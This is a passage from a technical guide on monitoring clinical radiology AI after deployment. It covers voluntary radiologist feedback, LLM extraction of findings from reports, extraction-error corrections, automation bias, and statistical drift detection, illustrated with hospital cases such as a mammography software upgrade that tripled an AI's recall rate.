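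Weighting by shift improves the estimate only if, within each shift, the rated cases resemble the unrated ones. Suppose the night radiologists were busy and mostly gave a rating when something was wrong. If they had rated all 1,000 results, they would have disagreed with 50. The true disagreement rate across both shifts would then be 150 / 2,000, or 7.5%, and weighting would have moved the estimate further from it. A department can weight for differences it has recorded, such as shift, scanner or reader, but not for a radiologist's tendency to comment only when something is wrong.

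Capture–recapture uses two incomplete lists of errors to estimate how many errors are on neither. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose that radiologists flag 40 AI errors in a month, an audit of the same month finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. Radiologists had flagged 10 of the audit's 50 errors, or 20%. If they flagged 20% of all errors, their 40 flags imply a total of 200:

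estimated errors = flagged × found by audit / found by both = 40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two lists contain 80 different errors, so about 120 of the estimated 200 would have escaped both. The estimate is uncertain because only ten cases appear on both lists. A version of the formula designed for small numbers gives a total of 189, with a 95% interval from about 108 to 271.

Several assumptions have to hold, and hospitals can easily break all of them:

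- The lists must be independent. Obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 20 errors in common instead of 10, the estimate would be 100.
- Every error must have some chance of appearing on each list. If the audit relies on the radiology report as its reference standard, a pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist missed can't appear on either, and the estimate leaves out all such cases.
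- The flags must be real errors. If adjudication shows that the AI was right in 10 of the 40 flagged cases, and none of those was on the audit's list, the estimate falls to 150.
- Staff must match the records correctly. If two of the ten shared cases have a mistyped examination number, the overlap appears to be 8 and the estimate rises to 250.
- Both lists must cover the same examinations and use the same definition of an error. A radiologist's complaint about slow results has no counterpart in an accuracy audit.

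An audit of a random sample with a good reference standard avoids most of these problems and estimates the error rate without using the flags. It also provides a check on the feedback by measuring the share of audited errors that radiologists had already flagged. In the example of 2,000 examinations a month, this share is 12% in the first month and 5% a year later, and dividing the number of flags by it gives the true totals of 100 and 200 errors. In practice, if an audit found 50 errors each time, about 6 would have been flagged in the first month and 2 or 3 a year later, a difference that chance could easily produce. A department that wants an error rate should therefore take it from the audit and not spend much effort on estimating it from voluntary flags.

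### What voluntary feedback finds that an audit does not

Voluntary feedback is better than an audit at finding rare faults because radiologists see every examination. If a tool attaches its result to the wrong side of the body once in every 5,000 examinations, a hospital with 24,000 examinations a year will have about five such cases. An annual audit of 400 random examinations has an 8% chance of including one. If radiologists flag only 12% of these faults, the department has a 44% chance of hearing about at least one during the year. Radiologists probably flag more than 12%, because the fault is easy to see and alarming.

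An audit also counts only the errors that its designers thought of. A pneumothorax audit records whether the AI was right about pneumothorax. It isn't designed to detect results that arrive after the report or a tool that has analysed the wrong series of images. In Montreal, users raised both problems within 13 weeks, but they could do so easily because the form offered those reasons. A fault that nobody had foreseen would have ended up among the nine marked "other". Kadoury and colleagues prefer typed fields to free text, which they consider useless for recalibrating a model. Typed fields are sensible for counting, but an unexpected fault doesn't fit them, so the form needs a comment box as well.

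Few documented cases show voluntary feedback helping to find a fault. In the clearest one, staff tickets helped Mayo Clinic find a photon-counting CT fault, although the tickets would have been useless for estimating a failure rate. There may be many more cases that nobody has written up. Harvey said at the 2026 congress that published post-market data make radiology AI look "incredibly safe" because so few people publish their reports. National incident databases collect some of the serious cases.

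Pesapane recommends writing one line every time the radiologist overrules the AI or the AI changes the radiologist's mind. After a year, he argues, the record shows where the tool fails in that department and on its patients, which no published validation study can do. The record lists only the failures one person noticed, so it can't show how common they are. A department can still act on it. If one line records that a head-CT tool for adults has processed a child's scan, the department can correct the reading list that afternoon without knowing the error rate.

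## Comparing AI output with radiologists' reports

A hospital that compares signed reports with the AI output gets feedback on nearly every examination without asking anyone for an extra click. The comparison has four steps:

1. Match the report to the AI output for the same examination.
2. Extract from the report whether the radiologist found the condition that the AI looks for.
3. Classify the pair as an agreement or a disagreement.
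4. Send the disagreements to a person for review.

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, describe a system of this kind that covers fourteen US hospitals. The AI checks each head CT scan for bleeding and sends a yes or no, which the system stores in a database. Once a day, a script fetches the new reports, extracts the impression (the radiologist's closing summary) from each, and prompts several large language models (LLMs) to state whether it describes an acute bleed.

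If the matching step starts from the AI's messages, it leaves out scans that the AI failed to process. Flanders and colleagues did not record how many such scans there were. A hospital should instead start from its list of eligible examinations, so that a scan with a report but no AI result counts as missing output.

The rule for deciding whether an AI output and a report agree can affect the disagreement rate more than the AI's accuracy does. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI output with reports on 650 scans and required both to match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. They agreed fully on only 104 scans (16%). In 206 of the other 546, they differed only over nodules or details that would not have affected the patient's care. Ignoring those differences would still leave 340 disagreements, more than half of all the scans. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed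 the discrepant scans and sided with the original report in all but two. For a tool like this, a department would do better to compare answers to a single question, such as whether the patient needs follow-up, and review a random sample of the disagreements.

### Extracting the finding from the report

The simplest extractor searches for a keyword such as "pneumothorax". It has to handle negation, because radiologists often mention a condition to say it is absent.

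| Wording in the report | Meaning | How a simple search can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "No effusion or pneumothorax" | Absent | It ignores only the exact phrase "no pneumothorax", so it counts this as present |
| "No change in the right pneumothorax" | Present | It sees "no" before the keyword and counts this as absent |
| "A small pneumothorax cannot be excluded" | Uncertain | It has to choose yes or no |
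| "Air at the right apex, as before" | Probably present | It finds no keyword |
| No mention of the pleura | Usually absent | It can't tell a negative finding from an omission |

Older language-processing software handles such phrases with prewritten rules, and it fails when a radiologist words things differently. An LLM processes the whole sentence and needs fewer rules. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tested this on a related task, judging whether a report agreed with an image classifier's scores. A small language model trained on 1,816 examples classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-based program. However, the researchers constructed the pairs for the test and have not yet tried the model on images with their own reports.

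LLMs also make mistakes. Flanders and colleagues asked the models about "intracranial" bleeding without explaining what to exclude, and the models often counted scalp bruises, which are outside the skull. The same wording produces this kind of error each time, so testing a few dozen reports before launch would probably reveal it.

Hedged wording is harder to fix because the answer may not be in the text. Two radiologists read 1,726 impressions for the same study and could not tell from 236 of them (14%) whether the patient had an acute bleed. Some contained little more than "no change". Most of these reports came from cases where the AI and the LLMs had disagreed, so the share among ordinary reports is probably lower. A hospital should still give its extractor a third answer, "uncertain", and count those reports separately.

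An LLM's uncertainty can help decide which reports a person should reread. Aguirre-Chavez and Sankaran (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, studied reports of CT scans of the heart's arteries. Uncertainty helped find extraction failures in a set of 1,077 vessels labelled by experts. It did not help find vessels where the CT report and a later invasive test disagreed, so low uncertainty about a report's contents does not mean the report is correct.

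Radiologists also miss some findings and leave others out on purpose. They may not mention a 3 mm nodule that needs no follow-up, or an old bleed that everyone on the ward knows about. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for checking CT reports, cites discrepancies in about 3–5% of routine interpretations, which is as large as many of the disagreement rates a hospital would want to track. According to SIIM, the radiologists at Greensboro Radiology treat the impression as a "soft label", a provisional answer that an expert may overturn.

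### The ensemble of language models

Flanders and colleagues tested whether several LLMs together read reports more reliably than one. They used 29,766 head CT scans from July 2024 to April 2025. A commercial Viz.ai tool had flagged 1,469 (4.9%) of them. Eight open-source LLMs and GPT-4o read the impression of every report. A report counted as positive by consensus if at least four of the eight open-source models found a bleed in it.

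Two radiologists set the reference standard by reading the reports' impressions without the images. They excluded 236 unclear impressions, which left 1,490. They had reviewed every case where their consensus disagreed with the Viz.ai tool, but only a few where it agreed.

| Extractor | Share of bleed reports it recognised | Share of no-bleed reports it recognised | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
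| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 85% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 95% | 38% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 55% | 45% | 51% |
| Consensus of eight | 88% | 37% | 65% |

The consensus of the eight models did worse than the best single models. A four-four tie counted as a bleed, and four of the models wrongly found a bleed in more than half of the no-bleed reports in this sample. When those four made the same mistake, the consensus was wrong even if the other four were right.

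Flanders and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an ensemble is more reliable than a single LLM, based on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.57 for all nine models together and 0.52 for GPT-4o alone. But these figures measure how well the labels agreed with the Viz.ai tool, and an extractor can agree with the tool more often without reading the reports more accurately. The nine-model ensemble and a smaller ensemble of the three best models might be better than their members, but Flanders and colleagues did not test either ensemble against the human readings.

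All the percentages in the table are lower than a hospital would find in ordinary reports, because misread reports tend to produce disagreements and the reviewers read every disagreement. The LLMs' consensus reading was wrong for about 520 of the 1,490 reports. In a live system, roughly a third of the apparent AI errors sent to a reviewer would therefore have been LLM misreadings.

### Other deployments

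A larger project had far fewer extraction errors. Carey's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* covers a 2025 study of 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US practices, of which an Aidoc tool had flagged 13,569. Radiologists checked 200 of the flagged scans. In 120, ChatGPT-4 Turbo had correctly found a bleed in the report. Carey's percentages imply that the other 80 were 72 false alarms by the Aidoc tool, 7 bleeds that radiologists had missed, and 1 extraction error, where the report described the bleed as an evolving fluid collection of mixed density.

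One error in 200 is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's much higher rate of 22% in the ensemble study, because the team drew its 200 at random from the flagged scans, whereas the ensemble study concentrated on disagreements. The team had also developed its instructions beforehand on a set of real reports. It checked only flagged scans, so it could not estimate how many bleeds the AI missed.

*Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a study summary on Aidoc's website, adds an explicit rule for drift. An LLM's reading of the report differed from the output of a pulmonary embolism tool on 373 of 11,999 scans (3.1%), and the rule raises an alarm when this rate stays above its 95% confidence limit for seven days in a row. There were about 26 scans and fewer than one disagreement a day, so the rule can only work on a running average over several weeks. The summary estimates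 that detecting a fall of 2–3% in specificity would take about three weeks, because disagreements would double or triple. That seems optimistic, since about 89% of the scans showed no embolus, and a fall of 2 to 3 percentage points would therefore add 1.8 to 2.7 points to the disagreement rate, bringing it to 4.9% to 5.8%, less than double.

Automatic extraction also makes it easy to break results down by type of patient. In *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024), a head-CT tool had a sensitivity of 92.2% against the reports, close to the 93.6% in its FDA clearance. Its sensitivity for outpatients was 87.4%, and a pulmonary embolism tool's was only 77.5% for outpatients. Both outpatient figures have wide confidence intervals. If they are right, a tool's overall sensitivity will fall when a hospital starts scanning a larger share of outpatients, even if its sensitivity within each group stays the same.

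### How extraction errors inflate disagreement

Suppose a careful reader would find that 30 of 1,000 reports, or 3%, disagree with the AI. An extractor that reads 97% of reports correctly, whether or not they contain the finding, identifies 29 of these disagreements and misses one. It also misreads 29 of the 970 reports that agree with the AI and counts them as disagreements. The department therefore sees 58 disagreements, a rate of 5.8%, and half of them are extraction errors.

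With d for the true disagreement rate and a for the share of reports that the extractor reads correctly:

observed rate = d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − a)

Solving for d gives the correction:

d = (observed rate + a − 1) / (2a − 1) = (0.058 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.94 = 0.03

Most extractors do better on one kind of report than on the other. The general version, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses both the extractor's sensitivity (the share of reports with the finding that it recognises) and its specificity (the share without the finding that it recognises):

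true share with the finding = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A department should apply the correction formula separately to the examinations that the AI flagged and to those it did not. In the pneumothorax audit of 1,000 radiographs, the AI did not flag 865, and the reports mentioned a pneumothorax in 9 of these. An extractor that correctly classifies 97% of both positive and negative reports would count about 34, because it would misread 3% of the 856 negative reports. This would lower the AI's apparent sensitivity, measured against the reports, from 90% to 71%. The formula corrects the extractor's positive rate of 0.0398 to (0.0398 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.94, or 0.0104, which is 9 of the 865.

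The extractor's specificity matters most when a condition is rare. False positives from the extractor may explain why the Viz.ai tool appeared to find only 46% to 53% of bleeds in the ensemble study. If an extractor wrongly finds a bleed in 3% of bleed-free reports, it adds about 850 false bleeds across that study's 29,766 scans, and each of those scans that the tool correctly left unflagged counts as a miss.

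The correction depends on how accurately the extractor's error rate is estimated. If a department tests its extractor on 200 reports and finds 6 errors, the error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. With an observed disagreement rate of 5.8%, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to 4.6%. The formula also assumes that the extractor makes errors equally often whether or not the AI and the radiologist disagree. Subtle findings probably violate this assumption, because they are hard for the AI to detect and radiologists describe them in vaguer words.

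Reviewing every disagreement avoids most of these problems. In the first example, a reviewer opens 58 reports, discards 29 as misread and keeps 29 of the 30 real disagreements. Recognizing a misread report takes less than a minute, so a clerk or trainee could discard those first and leave only the real disagreements for the expert. The formula is useful for following the monthly rate when nobody has time to review every case.

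### When the extractor or the report template changes

An update to the extractor can look like drift in the AI. If a department replaces an extractor that is right 97% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time, a true disagreement rate of 3% will appear to fall from 5.8% to 3.9%, as if the AI had improved. A less accurate extractor will make the AI seem to have got worse.

Flanders and colleagues show how large such a change can be by measuring the same Viz.ai results against four sets of labels from the same reports.

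| Source of the report labels | Tool's apparent PPV | Tool's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of eight open-source models | 74% | 46% |
| All nine models | 71% | 50% |
| Three best models | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-4o alone | 59% | 51% |

If a hospital changed from the consensus to GPT-4o between two quarters, PPV would fall by 15 percentage points even though the AI's output was identical.

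A department should therefore record the extractor's version and exact instructions, and keep both fixed as long as it can. When it has to change them, it should run the old and new extractors on the same stored reports and recalculate the earlier months with the new one. This requires keeping the AI results and the report text. In the trial of *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers lost part of the results from one of their two hospital trusts.

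Hospitals often change report templates without telling whoever monitors the AI. If a new template moves "Pneumothorax: yes/no" from the impression to the findings section, an extractor that reads only the impression will miss many pneumothoraces, and the AI's correct flags will be counted as false alarms. Templates can also change gradually. Cook and colleagues note that radiologists at Mayo Clinic often adapt them individually. Testing the extractor on about 200 recent reports that a person has also read, every few months and after every template change, would reveal the problem.

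Software that drafts the impression is a larger change. *Technological Innovation & Considerations for Post Market Performance Monitoring in Radiology* (Kottler, 2024) describes a test on 3,000 reports at Radiology Partners, a large US practice. The generated impressions had clinically significant errors in 4.8% of cases before radiologists edited them and in 1.0% afterward. Some drafts left out a finding that the radiologist had described elsewhere in the report. If such an omission remains after editing, an extractor that reads only the impression will attribute it to the radiologist and count the imaging AI's correct flag as a false alarm.

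### When the AI influences the report

Even a perfect extractor can't detect a fall in accuracy if radiologists rely on the AI. Suppose 100 patients have the condition. The AI finds 90 of them, and the radiologists confirm all 90 and catch 9 of the 10 it missed. The reports contain 99 cases, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 90 / 99, or 91%.

A year later, the AI finds only 80 of 100. The radiologists have come to trust it and catch 8 of the 20 it misses. Measured sensitivity is 80 / 88, which is again 91%.

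| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI finds | 90 | 80 |
| AI misses that radiologists catch | 9 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 91% | 91% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Cases that nobody reports | 1 | 12 |

The disagreements also fall slightly, from 9 to 8, while the number of patients with an unreported condition rises from 1 to 12. In general, with s for the AI's true sensitivity and c for the share of its misses that radiologists catch:

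measured sensitivity = s / (s + (1 − s) × c)

A fall in c raises the measured figure, so it can cancel out a fall in s. The drop in c from 90% to 40% is hypothetical and steep, but the mammography readers in Taib and colleagues' study also caught far fewer of the AI's misses when they could see its output.

If a radiologist accepts a false alarm and puts it in the report, the comparison counts it as a correct flag, and PPV rises. In the ensemble study, every radiologist could see the Viz.ai result while dictating, so the tool's agreement with the reports is probably higher than it would have been with independent reports.

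Rising agreement between readers and AI is therefore hard to interpret. The FAMOS researchers asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject AI results on 180 randomly chosen chest radiographs over ten sessions. The AI did not change. Agreement stayed at about 70% at one trust and rose from about 70% to a little over 80% at the other, according to the fitted model. The readers at the second trust may have learned when the AI was right or stopped checking it carefully, and nobody can tell which without a reference standard. The trend is also uncertain because it comes from only four people, one of whom agreed more over time and another less.

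### Getting an independent opinion

A hospital can ask radiologists to record a finding before they see the AI result. The software saves that first answer, shows the AI output and lets the radiologist revise the report. Only the first answer is compared with the AI output. It has to be in writing, because in the RSNA experiment wrong advice still swayed physicians who had looked at the image first. This takes extra time on every case, so a department might do it for one examination in twenty, chosen at random. It works less well for a triage tool, because moving a scan to the top of the list reveals the AI result before the radiologist reads the scan.

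Radiologists sometimes report a scan without opening the AI result, which makes their reports independent of it. The pulmonary embolism system described on Aidoc's website detected when a radiologist had not engaged with the AI result. The AI flagged 111 scans that radiologists had reported as negative. For 29 of these, the radiologist had not engaged with the result and the system sent an alert. Four of the 29 proved to have an embolus that the report had missed. A department could use the system's log of engagement to compare the AI with these independent reports. But radiologists may skip the AI result mainly on easy scans or busy nights, so these reports may not represent the rest.

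Blinded second reads, in which another radiologist sees neither the AI result nor the first report, come closest to measuring the problem directly. Kottler lists detecting automation bias as a strength of expert review, and cost and interruptions between reviews as weaknesses. Second reads also find few missed cases when a condition is rare. If the 100 patients in the example came from 10,000 examinations, a blinded read of 500 unflagged examinations would include, on average, fewer than one of the 12 unreported cases. Second reads are better suited to common findings, or to patient groups in which the condition is more common.

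Later tests can reveal cases that both the AI and the radiologist missed, and a computer can link the results to the original scan. Aguirre-Chavez and Sankaran did this for heart CT, matching reports with the results of invasive angiography within 90 days for 1,641 vessels from 729 patients. Verification bias remains a problem, since a patient whose CT looks normal to both the AI and the radiologist will seldom have an invasive test. Later scans ordered for another reason are less affected.

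Other AI models can check every scan, including those without a report. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect bleeding on head CT and compared them with an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 scans.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagrees | 848 | 454 |

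Fang and colleagues point out that the models and the tool were wrong together on only 4% of scans. But all five models shared the tool's error on 138 of the 592 scans it got wrong, or 23%. For missed bleeds, they shared its error on 21 of 60, or 35%. Most of these bleeds were very small, and a radiologist could easily overlook them too. Many of the alarms were also false, since the tool was right on 848 of the 1,302 scans where at least one model disagreed with it.

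To detect drift, the models would have to be unaffected by whatever causes the tool to make errors. If a new scanner alters the images in a way that is absent from all their training data, the models and the tool may fail together. Kottler warns that such ensembles may not detect drift without retraining. Training them also takes data that few hospitals have. The five models learned from 18,370 scans, and their performance levelled off only after about 10,000. Hospitals that can't train such models could compare two commercial tools on a sample of scans, although the tools may share weaknesses if their makers trained them on similar data.

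A sensible approach for most departments is to compare the AI's output with the radiologist's report on every examination, have radiologists record their own answer before seeing the AI's on a small random sample, and search later scans once a year for missed cases. If the AI's agreement with the final reports stays level while its agreement with the independent answers falls, radiologists are probably accepting the AI's errors.

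### When no radiologist reads the examination

If an AI reports normal chest radiographs by itself, the department has no human reports to compare with the AI's output and also loses its usual discrepancy audits. The manufacturer Oxipit already has European approval for such a product, but no hospital seems to have published monitoring results from live autonomous reading.

Nash and colleagues propose having radiologists read a random sample of the AI-normal radiographs, but detecting a fall in sensitivity this way can require reading most of them. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 radiographs are abnormal, and the AI detects 99% of these but calls only half of the 7,000 normal ones normal. A proportion of one half is within the range of the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, because developers set the threshold low to avoid misses. The AI reports 3,530 radiographs as normal, of which 30 (0.8%)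 are abnormal. If its sensitivity falls to 98%, the number of misses doubles to 60. To detect this reliably, a department needs about 2,800 readings before the change and 2,800 after it, according to the sample-size formula for two audits. If each sample came from 10,000 radiographs, radiologists would have to read about four-fifths of the films that the AI was supposed to save them from reading. A smaller sample spread over a year or pooled across several hospitals saves work but takes longer to reveal a fall.

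The sample should go into the ordinary reading list without a label, so that the AI's output can't influence the reading. Nash and colleagues suggest giving radiologists some random normal films anyway, to maintain their sense of what normal looks like, and letting trainees report films that the AI has classified as normal. Both could supply readings for monitoring, although a senior reader would need to check any trainee's reading that differs from the AI's.

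The department also has to define "normal" in advance. Some studies count only films with no abnormality as normal, while others accept minor or long-standing changes. If one reader accepts a healed rib fracture as normal and another does not, the apparent miss rate will depend on who reads the sample.

Treating doctors can also provide some feedback. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, they can ask a radiologist to review any film, and the department could track how often these reviews overturn the AI's result. Like voluntary feedback from radiologists, these requests depend on somebody suspecting an error. Doctors are most likely to ask for a review when a patient is clearly ill despite a normal report, and least likely to when an early lung cancer causes no symptoms. For those patients, the department has to search later CT scans and cancer registries and check the AI's output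 for the earlier radiograph.

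## Finding drift in images and system logs

Every examination an AI tool processes leaves an image, a file header and a few log entries, even if no radiologist comments on it. A hospital can analyse these the same day and so notice some changes much sooner than it would through an audit.

### What each signal can reveal

The AI platform's log records each run, its duration and its result. Nearly all scanners store images in the DICOM format, whose header lists the scanner model, the software version, the acquisition settings and the patient's age and sex. Software can also reduce the image itself to numbers that describe its appearance.

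| Signal | What a change may reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Run count | Images no longer reach the AI | Whether the results are right, or whether anyone uses them |
| Failed runs | A type of image that the AI can't process | Wrong results from runs that finished |
| Processing time | Overloaded computers or unusually large images | Whether the results are right |
| Flag rate | Shifted scores, a changed threshold, or more or less disease | Which of these happened |
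| Score distribution | A shift too small to move many cases across the threshold | Whether the scores still separate sick patients from healthy ones |
| Scanner model, software and settings | When and where equipment changed | Whether the change affects the AI |
| Patient age and sex | A new group of patients | Whether patients of the same age are sicker than before |
| Image appearance | Changes in contrast, noise or positioning that the header doesn't record | Whether the change affects the AI |

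The header fields worth tracking depend on the type of scan. For mammography, *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined machine version, X-ray tube voltage, two measures of exposure, compression paddle size, compression force and breast thickness.

Averages over a long period can hide a growing problem. When new photon-counting CT scanners at Mayo Clinic produced images that one algorithm couldn't handle, its monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. Long processing times were another sign of the problem. According to Cook and colleagues, the algorithm often ran for over 60 minutes on the large images before failing, longer than specialists typically needed to do the whole job without the AI.

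The flag rate is the most useful of these signals because it depends directly on sensitivity and specificity. With p for prevalence:

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If 1% of patients have the disease and the flag rate rises from 10% to 30%, at least 29% of all examinations are now false alarms, because at most 1% can be true positives. For a rare disease, a large rise in the flag rate therefore shows that specificity has fallen, even without adjudicating any cases. A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see, because a fall from 90% to 60% at the same prevalence lowers the flag rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

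A large fall in the flag rate also needs attention, though radiologists are less likely to complain about it. In the Swiss screening data from *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a single threshold flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% from Philips machines. The AI's sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens images and 65.7% on the Philips images. These figures compare machines rather than performance over time, and only 35 of the women screened on Philips machines had cancer. But if a clinic replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one, its radiologists might welcome the drop in false alarms without realising that the AI was missing about a third of the cancers.

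### Two algorithms that stopped running

Mayo Clinic's radiology algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week. The monitoring team receives a weekly email with the number of runs for each algorithm and plots the counts on control charts. In two cases the count fell to zero.

The first algorithm traces nerve fibres on brain MRI scans and normally ran about 29 times a week. The routing software selects images by their series description, a short text label in the image header. When the team investigated, it found no images with the expected label, and the MRI technologists confirmed that the label had changed. IT staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the routing rules.

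The second algorithm outlined the prostate on CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Its images still had the right label, but a change in the clinic's technical systems stopped them from reaching the algorithm. The person who had asked for the algorithm pointed out that another model was already available, so the team retired this one.

Neither algorithm had become less accurate, and an accuracy audit would have missed the fault because there were no results to audit. Cook and colleagues write that before the team began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

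A weekly count of zero can occur without a fault. One of the clinic's algorithms averages only three runs a week, so if scans arrive at random, about one week in twenty will have no runs. Two empty weeks in a row would be a better trigger for an alert. For a busy tool, the greater danger is a partial loss. If one of ten scanners stops sending images, the total falls by about a tenth, which could be mistaken for a quiet week. Counting each scanner's runs as a share of its eligible examinations makes such a loss obvious.

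### Testing whether a distribution has changed

Suppose a hospital upgrades an X-ray machine and compares the pneumothorax scores of the last 200 radiographs before the upgrade with those of the first 200 after it.

| AI score | Before | After | Cumulative share before | Cumulative share after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 40 | 50 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
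| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Above 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative shares, here 20 points or 0.20. (With the individual scores, the largest gap could be slightly bigger.) For samples of sizes n and m, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if the gap exceeds approximately:

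1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 200 radiographs in each group, the limit is 0.136, so the scores have changed. With 50 per group, the limit would be 0.27 and the same gap would not be significant. With 20,000, it would be 0.014, and the test would detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points, which might not matter in practice. A department can therefore use the p-value to judge how sure it can be that something changed, but it needs the size of the gap to judge how much.

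Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the size of the change directly. Write p and q for the shares in each score group before and after, and m for their average:

divergence = ½ × Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ × Σ q × log₂(q / m)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example it is 0.032. Some software returns the square root instead, which is 0.18, so a department that copies an alarm limit of 0.1 has to know which version the limit is for. A better way to choose a limit is to calculate the divergence between pairs of ordinary weeks from the baseline period and set the limit above nearly all of those values.

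Both methods work on one variable at a time. For categories such as sex or scanner model, the usual choice is a chi-squared test, which compares how often each category occurs. Guan and colleagues describe CheXstray, a monitoring system that applies the KS and chi-squared tests to the headers, appearance and AI scores of chest radiographs. Detecting a new scanner model requires no statistical test, and at Mayo Clinic the first image from one triggers an alert.

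Image appearance may take hundreds of numbers to describe, and the methods for comparing them are more complicated. One is maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole sets of numbers at once. Another is to train a second model to tell old images from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the images probably haven't changed in any way it can detect. Guan and colleagues also describe a detector that combines the AI's outputs with the images' appearance to distinguish a change in disease prevalence from a change in image appearance.

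A department that tests 20 variables every week at the 5% level should expect one false alarm a week even if nothing changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, here giving 0.25% for each. That cuts the false alarms to two or three a year, but it raises the KS limit for two groups of 200 from 0.136 to about 0.18, so the department would now miss a gap of 0.15.

### The mammography upgrade

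Researchers ran a commercial breast-screening AI on stored 2016–2019 mammograms from Grampian, Scotland, and published their results in 2023. The AI's recall rate tripled after a mammography software upgrade (the recall rate is the share of women the AI would call back for more tests). The Royal College of Radiologists' summary of the case merges two findings, the tripling and a recall rate of nearly 50%.

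The figure of nearly 50% came from the manufacturer's preset threshold. At that threshold, the AI flagged 47.7% of 55,916 mammograms over the whole period, not just after the upgrade. Nobody had previously evaluated it on images from this model of mammography machine.

The AI's recall rate tripled after the manufacturer had set a higher threshold for the site. The researchers plotted the rate by month and saw it jump on four machines, on different dates. They found from the image headers that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one.

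The AI software stayed the same throughout. The first human reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, so a sudden change in the patients is unlikely to explain the AI's extra flags. Since screening found cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, nearly all of those flags must have been false alarms. The false alarms harmed no one because the AI played no part in anyone's care.

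The manufacturer then calculated one threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, the AI flagged 13.0% of the mammograms in a separate test set, including 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261. The upgraded machines had not yet imaged enough cancers to set the new threshold, so the researchers had to supply another 35. At Grampian's rate of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a service would have to screen more than 4,000 women to find that many.

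The staggered upgrade dates made the cause easy to identify. If the service had upgraded all the machines on one day, other events that week would have been harder to rule out. A hospital with several machines can do the same by upgrading one first and watching its flag rate for a few weeks before upgrading the rest.

### When the images change but accuracy holds

A KS test reacts to any difference in the images, including those that don't affect the AI. A shift that does affect the AI may change some measures of accuracy but not others.

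Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI in shadow mode at 12 screening sites in London in 2023. They had chosen its thresholds partly using mammograms from 2016. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Anyone monitoring the AI's recall rate would have concluded that it was failing.

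But the AI separated cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had in the older images. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen breast with cancer gets a higher score than one without, was 0.98 for both sets of images. The scores had shifted, so the threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers raised it based mainly on the recall rates, without waiting for years of follow-up, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AUC warrants some caution because the live period included only 73 cancers, and some of the researchers work for Google.

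Small changes are hard to confirm. Recall rates in the same project varied widely from week to week, so Kelly and colleagues warn that drift is hard to detect in a population with so little disease.

### When accuracy falls but the signals don't change

A tool can get worse while its flag rate stays the same if it loses some true positives and gains the same number of false positives. In the earlier table of 1,000 radiographs, the AI flagged 90 pneumothoraces and 45 other radiographs. If it later flagged 75 pneumothoraces and 60 others, the flag rate would still be 13.5%, but sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 75%.

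A new version of the AI can change the results even when the images stay the same. In the Royal College of Radiologists' lung-nodule example, the hospital noticed discrepancies soon after an update and then audited scans that both versions of the tool had analysed. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and the differences in the College's chart range from 13 fewer nodules on a scan to 10 more. The College doesn't name the tool or the hospital, or say how many scans the audit covered, so the 80% figure illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

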